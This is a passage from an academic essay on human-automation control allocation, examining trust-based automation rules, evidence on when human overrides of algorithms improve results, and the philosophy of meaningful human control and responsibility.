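Researchers call automation adaptable if the person changes the allocation of control, and adaptive if the machine does. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) note that adaptive systems change their behaviour "often without explicit instructions from their users". O'Hara and Higgins's report for the US nuclear regulator lists poor performance and high workload among the usual triggers. A trust-based rule is adaptive automation with estimated trust as its trigger, whereas the engineer's button makes the robot adaptable.

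Miller and Parasuraman (2007) make the best-known case for adaptable automation in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*. They argue that people should be able to delegate to machines much as they delegate to other people. They expect benefits including better awareness of the situation, more accurate use of automation, a more balanced workload and greater acceptance. In *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013) aim to give the operator all the flexibility that a human supervisor has.

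Delegation conveys the supervisor's judgment in a way that an estimate of her trust does not. Miller (2014) explains in *Trust and Delegation* that delegating expresses what the supervisor intends and forms a kind of contract, in which she agrees not to blame a subordinate who stays within the task she set. If the engineer tells the robot to inspect the corridor and keep a metre from the gas pipe, she can later check what it did against what she asked for. If the robot takes over because she seemed relaxed, she has given no such instruction, and the limits of its permission are unclear.

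The main drawback of adaptable automation is that the operator has to notice that a change is needed, decide on it and make it, often when she is already busy. She may not notice in time. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites research in which people were overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload, and other studies in which adaptable automation brought only limited improvement.

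More choice does not always lead to more accurate use, either. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) studied people who used automated advice to manage uninhabited vehicles. Participants who could choose how much the system revealed about its advice used the advice no more accurately than with a fixed setting. Because they were choosing how much information to see, the result is only indirect evidence about choosing who drives, but it counts against assuming that operators know which setting will serve them best.

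### Robots that can switch by themselves

In *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) tested letting a robot's software change who drives. Operators could steer with a joypad or let the robot navigate to a point on a map. In some runs only the operator could switch between the two modes, and in others the software could too.

The software acted on the robot's progress rather than on trust. It kept comparing the robot's speed with the speed at which an ideal planner would be approaching the goal, and smoothed the shortfall:

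E(t) = 0.06·e(t) + 0.94·E(t − 1)

Here e(t) is the current shortfall and E(t) is the smoothed one. The software switched control once E reached roughly 0.07 metres per second, unless the robot was reversing, because that suggested someone was freeing it from a corner. The shortfall for a stationary robot is 0.1, so E rises from zero past 0.07 after 20 updates.

The researchers chose the values 0.06 and 0.07 by replaying earlier runs in which people had done all the switching and finding which values best reproduced when those people switched. The software therefore forecast when operators would switch control themselves, as the defender's reply requires.

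In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena and back. Artificial sensor noise hindered the robot's own navigation in one area, and in another the operators had to compare pictures of rotated objects while the robot needed attention. In the second, 12 people sent a real robot through part of a university building to look for hazard signs and stuffed animals representing victims, and had to mark what they found on a floor plan. An unexpected box and some shiny surfaces made navigation harder for the robot.

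| Experiment | Who could switch | Time to finish | Workload (0–100) | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot | Operator only | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulated robot | Operator or software | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 13.6 |
| Simulated robot | Software only | 392.3 s | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Real robot | Operator only | 327.9 s | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Real robot | Operator or software | 349.5 s | 29.9 | 15.1 |
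| Real robot | Nobody (joypad throughout) | 366.3 s | 38.9 | None |

With the simulated robot, people finished faster and found the work easier when the software could switch too. But they had done their operator-only runs on the same course seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the gain. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average.

For the real robot, the researchers varied the order of the conditions to rule out practice effects, and the advantage disappeared. Operators were reliably faster when they did all the switching than when they used the joypad alone. When the software could switch as well, their times did not differ reliably from either of the other conditions. Letting the software make some of the switching decisions also made no reliable difference to operators' workload, compared with leaving all of them to the operator.

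Chiou and colleagues attribute this to a conflict for control. Some operators drove up to a hazard sign to read it, or were still working their way past the box. The software detected that the robot was not progressing towards its original goal and gave control to the robot's own navigation, and the operators then took it back. The switch counts fit this account. The software made 3.4 of the 15.1 switches and the operators made the other 11.7, compared with 9.1 when nobody interfered.

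Many participants said they generally trusted the software but felt unable to drive freely and sometimes found it intrusive. Others considered it redundant, since switching by hand was easy enough. This is a particular problem for trust-based allocation, because a rule that measured these operators' trust correctly would have registered it as fairly high and let the robot take over while they were reading the sign. They objected because the software had no information about what they were trying to do.

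### Trust ratings and awareness of the situation

In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) asked 20 people how much they trusted a simulated rescue robot after each of five runs. Ten of them did all the switching between manual and autonomous driving, and the other ten shared it with the software. Trust did not correlate in either group with how much of the time the robot drove itself or how often control changed. The groups were small and the ratings mostly above four out of five, so a correlation would have been hard to detect. Still, the result does not support inferring trust from past reliance.

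In the group that shared switching, trust rose from 4.6 to 4.9 over the five runs, so people can come to trust a robot that takes the initiative. It is less clear what they trusted it to do, because the questions did not separate trust in the robot's driving from trust in its choice of when to drive. The engineer might be happy for the robot to drive down the corridor but not for it to decide when she should stop driving, and a single figure for her trust cannot represent both attitudes.

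*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compared switching by the operator with switching by the robot in a simulated office, while participants also worked on a second task. When the robot did the switching, the work was more efficient and the workload lower, but participants were less aware of the situation than when they switched themselves, a change that operators may not notice.

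If the only aim is to get the robot through the office quickly, this favours letting the robot switch. But the engineer can't answer for the result, or even notice that the robot's estimate of her trust is wrong, unless she knows where the robot is and what it is doing.

### When an estimate could carry the operator's judgment

A defender can answer much of this. An engineer with three robots is still too busy to approve every handover, and one of Chiou's participants found it reassuring that the robot would do something useful even if neglected. If the engineer can see and correct the estimate, and has agreed that the robot may act on it, she may have delegated the handover, as the manager delegated small orders to his assistant.

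Delegation can be quick, however, so a busy operator need not rely on an estimate of her trust. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes software that works like a sports team's playbook. The operator calls a "play" by name and the software fills in the details. In a prototype for unmanned combat aircraft, an operator could make a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. Operators can also set priorities in advance for situations they cannot foresee in detail. The engineer could tell all three robots before the shift to drive themselves in corridors and wait for her near gas pipes.

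No set of instructions covers everything, though. Miller accepts that any useful delegation leaves something to the subordinate, who has to rely on assumptions that nobody stated. Human colleagues share many of these assumptions, but machines may not. An estimate of the operator's wishes could help to fill the gaps, on several conditions:

- **Agreement to the rule.** The engineer has to know what the software measures, what it infers and which changes of control it may make. Leaving the system on because it came with the robot would be acceptance, which is not enough.
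- **Priority for her decisions.** If she takes over, or tells the robot to carry on although she distrusts it, that decision has to last until she changes it or an agreed limit applies. Chiou's software waited a couple of seconds after each switch before it could switch again, and this was too short to prevent the conflict.
- **Visible reasons.** The same software announced each switch with an alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen. Operators therefore knew that control had changed, but they also need to know why if they are to correct a mistaken estimate.
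- **A test against her own choices.** Designers can let the software record what it would have done while she does the switching, and then compare the two. Predicting her answers to a trust questionnaire is not enough, since the engineer who wanted to test the update would have reported low trust and left the robot in control.
- **Restraint under uncertainty.** Where the evidence is ambiguous, the software should normally leave control where it is or ask her. Vogl likewise treats deliberate non-intervention as a legitimate choice, but warns that a failure to detect risk does not mean the operator is safe. A takeover when she cannot respond at all needs a justification other than her trust, such as her approval in advance of emergency action.

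These conditions bring back some of the work that the estimate was supposed to save. Suppose the software makes 15 handovers in an hour and the engineer would have chosen 12 of them. She has to reverse only three, whereas with a button she would have made all the changes herself. But she doesn't know in advance which three are wrong, so she has to check all 15. The software therefore saves her some button presses but little attention.

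She can also save attention if she agrees to let some mistakes pass. That may be sensible in an empty corridor, where a wrong handover causes a scratch or a few seconds' delay and she can easily reverse it. Near the gas pipe, she would have to check every handover, and it would be simpler for the robot to wait until she tells it who should drive.

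## Whether operators' overrides improve results

An engineer who decides whether she or the robot drives will sometimes overrule the robot when it would have done better. Her authority is easier to defend if her overrides improve results overall, which they can do even if she is the worse driver.

### How a worse driver can help

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 runs, 900 through corridors and 100 over rubble. As in the earlier example, it collides in 2% of corridor runs and 12% of rubble runs when it controls itself, and in 5% and 6% when the engineer controls it. The rubble fell last night, so the robot's map doesn't show it, but the engineer can recognise it in the camera image.

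| Who drives | Collisions in corridors | Collisions on rubble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot everywhere | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| The engineer everywhere | 45 | 6 | 51 |
| The engineer on rubble, the robot elsewhere | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| The engineer in 100 runs picked at random | 20.7 | 11.4 | 32.1 |

The engineer would have far more collisions than the robot if she drove everywhere, but she prevents six by taking over only on rubble. She needs information that the robot lacks to do this, and she has to use it selectively. If the map showed the rubble, a designer could program the robot to hand over control there, and the engineer's judgment about when to take over would add nothing.

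Each time the operator takes over on rubble, she prevents 0.06 collisions on average, and each time she takes over in a corridor, she causes 0.03. Her overrides therefore reduce collisions overall as long as more than a third of them are on rubble.

An operator who overrides a machine doesn't necessarily have information it lacks. Air traffic controllers sometimes reject their own solutions when a machine replays them, and fear of blame can lead people either to override a machine or to defer to it. Researchers therefore have to compare the results of overriding with what the machine would have achieved.

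### Call screeners with a faulty risk score

Some of the best evidence for deferring to people comes from a software fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated by a statistical model from administrative records. If the model rates a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the software labels the investigation mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

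The software wrongly filled in some of the model's inputs with zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later analyzed 11,802 referrals, comparing recalculated scores with the workers' decisions.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that had the label by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these choices, as the agency accepted for services more than half of the investigated families in that range whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

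The workers paid some attention to the tool. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers caught the errors partly because they could still open the original records, which contained the correct family history, and had learned to read them before the score existed. The errors arose because the model had lost information it should have had. The workers' success is therefore a good reason to keep people who can overrule a faulty system, but weaker evidence that they would improve on one with the right inputs.

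### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

The results were much worse for the bail judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. These judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and by law must consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. An algorithm scores this risk from facts such as age and criminal record, and recommends release or detention. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city on the US east coast between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

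Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. A lenient judge's defendants may also commit more misconduct simply because she releases riskier people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared her decisions with releasing the 85% who had the lowest risk scores. The court assigns judges to cases almost at random, and some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used the behaviour of those judges' defendants to estimate what similar people detained by stricter judges would have done.

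The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, though this figure is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases helped predict her performance in the second half, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

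The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and in cases with similar risk scores and criminal records. Their better results seem to come from how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems. The review *Man and machine* (2026) treats this explanation as suggestive because the study had only 62 judges.

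The city's algorithm was a simple points system. When the researchers compared the judges with a machine-learning model instead, the share who did worse rose to 95%. As software improves, fewer people may get better results by overriding it, even if some still have information it lacks.

### Merchants who keep products on the shelf

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested overrides at a retailer of replacement car parts. Software flagged products for removal from stores, and merchants could override it to keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They reduced it for mature and declining products but increased it for products whose sales were still growing.

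A likely reason is that newer products have shorter sales histories, so the software has less to learn from and the merchant has more to add. A later experiment at an American car-parts chain fits this explanation. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that letting people there adjust the forecasts used by the inventory software raised profits by 4.92% on average. Products with little historical data were among those that benefited most. The software still calculated the order from the adjusted forecasts, so the result does not show that people should overrule the order itself.

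### Overrides of newer systems

Studies from 2025 and 2026 also show mixed results. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,490 loans that 24 loan officers at a Chinese company approved in 2024. An AI model analysed more than 20,000 variables about each applicant and recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then interviewed the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms, but the officers' changes reduced the value of about 43% of the loans.

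The estimate for the AI depends on assumptions, including that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms. The officers also lent larger amounts than the AI recommended, which accounts for much of the difference in profit. The average gain is therefore less certain than the finding that the value of overrides varied widely from loan to loan.

*The Power of Disagreement* (2025), another lending experiment, found that people and software together outperformed either alone. Co-author Tian Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that following the algorithm was usually sensible, and that the gains came from a few corrections. Evaluators did best when they overrode the algorithm because its stated reasons seemed to contradict each other. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

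Radiologists often have information that an AI lacks, such as a patient's history, but they may combine it badly with the AI's prediction. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which this information improved professional radiologists' performance, but AI predictions made no difference on average. One of the researchers told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that the AI helped when it was confident but made radiologists less accurate when it was uncertain.

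Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of what they already knew. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. If the AI's warning is based on the same shadow, it adds no new evidence. A radiologist who treats it as independent multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 16:9, or 64%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) builds a general model in which this mistake and the amount of shared information determine whether the person, the AI or the two together should decide.

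In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions. The physicians then saw an answer and its sources from a language-model assistant built on Llama-4 Scout, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions, but the paper's counts imply that the assistant alone was right 87.5% of the time. The physicians departed from the assistant to give a right answer 31 times when it was wrong, and a wrong answer 67 times when it was right.

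This comparison is somewhat unfair to physicians, who could not examine a patient and had only the written question, so despite their expertise they had little information that the assistant lacked. Physicians may do better when they have more than a question to work from, though the evidence is thin. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians adopted AI suggestions selectively and made very few harmful changes. One rejected the AI's advice to start thyroid medication before a confirmatory test.

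### A reason to override and a level of trust

Overrides seem to help when people have a good reason to doubt the machine in a particular case. A general level of trust covers many cases, so it is a much weaker guide to when to override. Suppose two engineers each take over in 100 of the 1,000 runs. One chooses the runs on rubble and has 24 collisions in total, while the other chooses at random and has about 32. Software that infers trust from the number of takeovers would give both engineers the same trust score.

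Among the bail judges, too, a rule that gave more discretion to those who overrode the algorithm most often would not have picked out the 10% who improved on it. In the lending experiment that Lu describes, showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made their overrides more accurate without substantially changing how often they disagreed with it. Tracking only how often they disagreed would not have revealed the improvement.

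Chen and colleagues found that when an officer noted that a borrower's family would help with repayment, the officer's changes added about half a percentage point more profit, relative to the size of the loan, than on other loans. When an officer asked to see documents that the AI had already processed, the changes added about half a point less. The researchers interpret these requests as a sign of general aversion to algorithms. That interpretation is debatable, since an officer might ask for documents because something about the borrower looked suspicious, and the result for document requests weakened when the researchers considered all the factors together.

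People who generally distrust a machine will not necessarily override it when it is wrong. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports an experiment in which teachers were more likely to accept a wrongly harsh grade if they believed it came from an AI rather than a colleague. If people discount every recommendation equally, distrust can also make no difference to which errors they catch. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, showing staff a more favourable score for an applicant did not meaningfully raise the applicant's chance of admission. This protects applicants from arbitrary differences between scores, but it does not show that staff can tell which scores are wrong.

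Operators may override a machine they trust, like the engineer who takes over to look at a crack. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a call worker may believe the risk score and still decide against an investigation, perhaps because the agency has recently investigated the family.

Giving a machine the same weight in every case is a mistake even when the weight is right on average. The introduction to the special issue describes experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people forecast demand by taking a fixed average of their own prediction and an algorithm's. Suppose a shop manager always gives the algorithm a weight of 0.7. It predicts sales of 100, but she knows that a competitor has just closed and correctly expects 200. Her combined forecast is only 130. In an ordinary week, the algorithm again predicts 100 and she has a hunch that sales will be 120. Her combined forecast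 is 106, but she should have left it at 100. Raising or lowering the weight would improve one forecast and worsen the other. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem, because they could then judge whether they knew something relevant that the algorithm had not used.

A trust-based rule can respond to one justified override by allocating many later runs badly. Suppose the engineer sees fresh rubble, rightly takes over from a robot that was about to drive into it, and loses some trust in the robot. The software detects the drop and assigns her the next 50 runs, 45 in corridors and five on rubble. Because the rule gives her the corridors as well as the rubble, she will average 2.55 collisions over those runs, whereas the robot would have averaged 1.5.

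A defender could reply that trust can be specific too. An operator with high functional specificity, in Lee and See's sense, trusts the robot in corridors but not on rubble, so a rule that tracked her trust from moment to moment would reflect her reason for overriding. But the robot cannot detect the rubble, so its software would have to infer her distrust from a glance or a change in her heart rate and respond before the robot reached the rubble. If she has time to notice the rubble, she can usually press the button. She can also record her reason, which lets her employer check it against later collisions and add the rubble to the robot's map.

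## Whether meaningful human control requires the operator's endorsement

When an engineer records why she took over from a robot, the robot's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood the situation. People who call for meaningful human control want this to be possible for every machine that can do serious harm. The third argument for trust-based allocation starts from this demand. Its two claims are that a machine is under meaningful human control only if the responsible person endorses how it acts, and that her trust in the machine shows whether she does.

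### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets by themselves once someone has launched them. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, brought the phrase into wide use in the early 2010s. The group holds that humans, rather than computers, should control decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them.

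Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe the worries behind the principle of meaningful human control. Robots may be unable to tell soldiers from civilians or to judge whether an attack is proportionate. Some critics, including the Holy See, think it is wrong for a machine to decide whether a person lives or dies, however good its judgment. When a robot kills the wrong people, there may be nobody it is fair to blame, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap.

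Many governments and scholars accepted the principle of meaningful human control before anyone had worked out what it required. Having a person present is not enough. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the attack, but he has too little information to control it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore propose that a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing.

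### Tracking the right reasons

The tracking condition requires a system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", in a way that people can demonstrate and verify. It must also respond to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would call off an attack because children are near the target, the weapon must detect the children and not fire.

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. For a weapon's software to track whether children are present, two things must be true:

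- If there were no children, the software would not report any.
- If there were children, the software would report them.

These are claims about what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record does not establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

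A trust-based rule can likewise fail to track the operator's reasons for taking control. Suppose a rescue worker walks into the corridor where the inspection robot is driving. The engineer now has a strong reason to take over, but if she hasn't seen him, her trust stays the same and so does the allocation of control. If the robot later clips a door frame in an empty room, her trust falls and the rule gives her control, although there is nothing in the room to damage. A rule based only on the robot's collision record would not respond to the rescue worker either, so this is no reason to prefer reliability to trust.

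The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, but these may not be the operator's. The condition leaves open whether the system should respond to the operator, the designers, or the legislators who set its rules. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a self-driving car should obey the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. They add that designers can meet the condition by changing the system's surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under control if it had a separate lane, and a locked door could keep rescue workers out of a robot's corridor.

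### Tracing the outcome to a person

The tracing condition is about people. Among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one person who meets two requirements:

- **Understanding.** She knows, or is in a position to know, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- **Awareness of responsibility.** She realises, or is in a position to realise, that others may justifiably react to her morally, for instance by blaming her, because of those effects and her role.

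Philosophers use "tracing" to mean holding someone responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases involving several people and a machine.

The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders know they will have to answer for it, but they have had little training and overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that this leaves a responsibility gap, even though the programmers meet one requirement and the commanders meet the other.

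### An argument from ownership

Both conditions adapt a theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have causes outside their control. In their account, a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it, which means that the process leading to the action responds well enough to reasons and is her own. Tracking comes from the first requirement and tracing from the second.

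A process becomes a person's own when she takes responsibility for it. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may judge her morally for this, and both beliefs must be appropriately based on her evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. He can't blame the coin, because he knows the result is random and has chosen to rely on it. A brainwashed person may also respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's.

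A defender of trust-based allocation can build on this idea:

1. A person is responsible for what a process does only if the process is her own.
2. A machine that acts for someone is part of the process through which that person acts.
3. A process is a person's own only if she understands and endorses it.
4. Meaningful human control is control that suffices to keep someone responsible.
5. So a machine is under meaningful human control only if someone understands and endorses how it acts.
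6. That person must be the operator.
7. The operator's trust shows whether she endorses how the machine acts.
8. So the machine should take control only as far as its operator trusts it.

The argument explains why it is wrong to install a robot overnight and tell the engineer in the morning that she will be accountable for it. It also has some support in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording. They say that a system is under meaningful human control only if its actions trace to "relevant understanding and endorsing by some human person".

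Step 1 is plausible for moral blame, but not for every kind of legal responsibility. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for damage that its machine causes even if nobody there understood the machine. Criminal law usually requires more, such as knowledge and intention, so the argument applies better to criminal guilt than to compensation.

Step 2 extends a theory about human minds to machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defend this by appealing to philosophers who hold that a person's thinking can extend into the tools she uses. But a manufacturer can replace a robot's software overnight, faster than a person's habits usually change. An engineer who has taken responsibility for last month's robot has therefore not necessarily taken responsibility for this month's. She would have to take responsibility again after every major update, although her trust in the old version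 might carry over to the new one.

### Owning a machine without approving of it

"Endorse" in step 3 could mean either that a person approves of how the machine acts, or only that she accepts that it acts for her and that she will answer for it. Fischer and Ravizza's theory requires only something like the second. The man who tosses the coin may meet that requirement even if he thinks tossing a coin is a foolish way to decide. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the word "endorse" when they explain the tracing condition, but neither of its two formal requirements mentions approval.

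It would also be strange if responsibility depended on approval. Suppose the engineer knows the robot's record and thinks it is too clumsy to drive near gas pipes, but sends it in anyway because she wants to go home. If it breaks a pipe, her disapproval of its driving makes her conduct worse. If responsibility required approval, people could escape blame for what a machine does by disapproving of it while they used it.

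The engineer would be less responsible if her employer had threatened to fire her unless she sent the robot in. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an example in which a captain makes a man called Jim choose one prisoner to be shot, and will have all of them shot if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility for the death to the captain, who created the dilemma. The employer would likewise bear much of the responsibility for the gas pipe. But that is because the employer pressured the engineer, and it would be just as true if she liked the robot.

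The responsible person's approval does not make a machine's actions good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. In their view, the weapon meets both conditions for meaningful human control, because it responds to the commander's bad reasons and the commander understands what it will do. The commander is plainly culpable. They therefore treat meaningful human control as necessary for a system to be morally good, but not sufficient.

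Step 3 is therefore defensible if endorsing a machine means accepting responsibility for it. The engineer can do this once, before the shift, and her acceptance still holds as her trust rises and falls. Her considered agreement with how the robot drives may still be valuable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify someone to blame afterwards. An engineer who has agreed to the robot's role may well watch it more carefully than one who resents it. That is a reason to seek her agreement, but her responsibility does not depend on it.

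### An operator who trusts too much

Suppose the engineer believes that the robot collides in 2% of runs over rubble, when the true figure is 12%. A trust-based rule lets the robot drive itself over rubble because she trusts it there. But she doesn't understand what it can do, so she seems to fail the first requirement of tracing just where the rule gives the robot control.

The requirement is slightly weaker than this, because being in a position to understand is enough. If the collision records were on her desk and she had time to read them, her responsibility can trace back to her failure to read them, much as the drunk driver's traces back to his drinking. If the manufacturer kept the figures secret, she was not in that position, and the robot is outside meaningful human control unless someone else meets the condition. Her trust is equally high in both cases, so an employer could not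 tell them apart by measuring it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how much there can be to understand with a list by Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Before deploying an autonomous weapon, a general has to consider:

- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with weapons that people operate, and whether civilians may be nearby
- whether it can comply with humanitarian law in that particular place
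- whether the mission may need closer human supervision
- whether the general or the staff can deactivate it immediately
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over
- how well its operators are trained

A general could trust the weapon completely without knowing any of this. Official procedures may require commanders to assess all of it, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can do so in practice without better training. They also cite research suggesting that people who increasingly depend on computers for their decisions may feel less responsible for the consequences. If that is right, growing trust could weaken both an operator's understanding and her awareness of her responsibility.

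### A designer or commander in the operator's place

Step 6 requires endorsement from the operator, but anyone involved in the machine's design or use can meet the tracing condition. In earlier work on pilots and collision-avoidance systems, van den Hoven argued that pilots have a duty to check, before they enter a working environment, whether it will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked but did not may be responsible if he is later locked into a system that prevents him from avoiding a collision.

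No pilot can check everything, however. Pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them fails, that person may be responsible for a resulting accident. Designers also have a duty to make it reasonably easy for users to find out what the system will do.

Writers on autonomous weapons disagree about how close the responsible person must be to the attack. Peter Asaro, a critic of these weapons, holds that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it begins. Mark Roorda argues that commanders can keep control without such an operator if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an outcome from far away or long beforehand, but disagree that existing procedures will be enough for future weapons.

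Auto-GCAS, the system that pulls fighter aircraft away from the ground, shows why step 6 is too strong. An unconscious pilot cannot understand or endorse anything, but the system could still meet the tracing condition through developers who know its limits and accept responsibility for them.

This does not make it fair to blame the operator, though. If only the designer understands the robot, an employer who blames the operator for a collision is using her as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A weaker version of step 6 therefore still holds. If an organisation intends to hold the operator responsible for what the machine does, the operator herself, and not just a designer, has to meet the tracing condition.

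### Four engineers and a pile of rubble

Even where the operator is the right person, step 7 requires that her trust shows she endorses the machine. Suppose four engineers each have to decide whether to let the robot drive itself over rubble, and nobody else involved meets the tracing condition.

| Engineer | Trusts the robot there | Understands what it can do | Knows she may be blamed | Approves of letting it drive | Meets the tracing condition |
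|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Beth | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | Has not considered it | No |
| Dina | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Ana has only the manufacturer's brochure, which does not mention rubble. Beth expects a collision, but the radio link is too weak for her to steer, and only the robot can check for a gas leak. Carla has studied the robot's record, but her employer has told her that the manufacturer is responsible for any damage, and she cannot know that this is false. Dina is the engineer who wants to go home.

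A trust-based rule would let the robot drive for Ana and Carla, who don't meet the tracing condition, and stop it from driving for Beth and Dina, who do. Stopping it for Dina may be good, since the robot is likely to break something. But the rule would also overrule Beth's considered decision, even though it is meant to respect her judgment.

These cases are chosen to separate trust from the other attitudes, but in practice trust will often accompany them. An engineer who trusts the robot because she has studied its record may also meet the tracing condition. A defender could therefore propose counting only well-founded trust, but then she meets the condition because of her understanding, which her employer can check more directly by asking her how often the robot collides on rubble and who will be accountable if it does.

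A manufacturer can also increase trust without increasing understanding, for example by giving the robot a calm, friendly voice. Fischer and Ravizza's ownership requirement rules out some influences of this kind, including subliminal persuasion and strong nudging. This is a problem for Saeidi and Wang's algorithm, which gradually leads operators towards a better allocation. The algorithm may reduce collisions, but an operator who doesn't know it is influencing her has a weaker claim that the result is her own decision.

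### Ability, authority and the role of the human

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, try to turn tracking and tracing into properties that engineers can design for. They propose four:

1. The designers define explicitly the morally significant situations in which the system ought to operate, and the system stays within them.
2. The humans and the software have appropriate and compatible representations, so that they do not work from conflicting pictures.
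3. The responsibility that others attribute to a person is in proportion to that person's ability and authority to control the system.
4. There are explicit links between the software's actions and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The first property separates what a system can do from what it ought to do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a hammer, which can injure someone but ought to be used on nails. A robot might be able to cross a room full of injured people without hitting anyone, but its designers could still decide that it ought not to.

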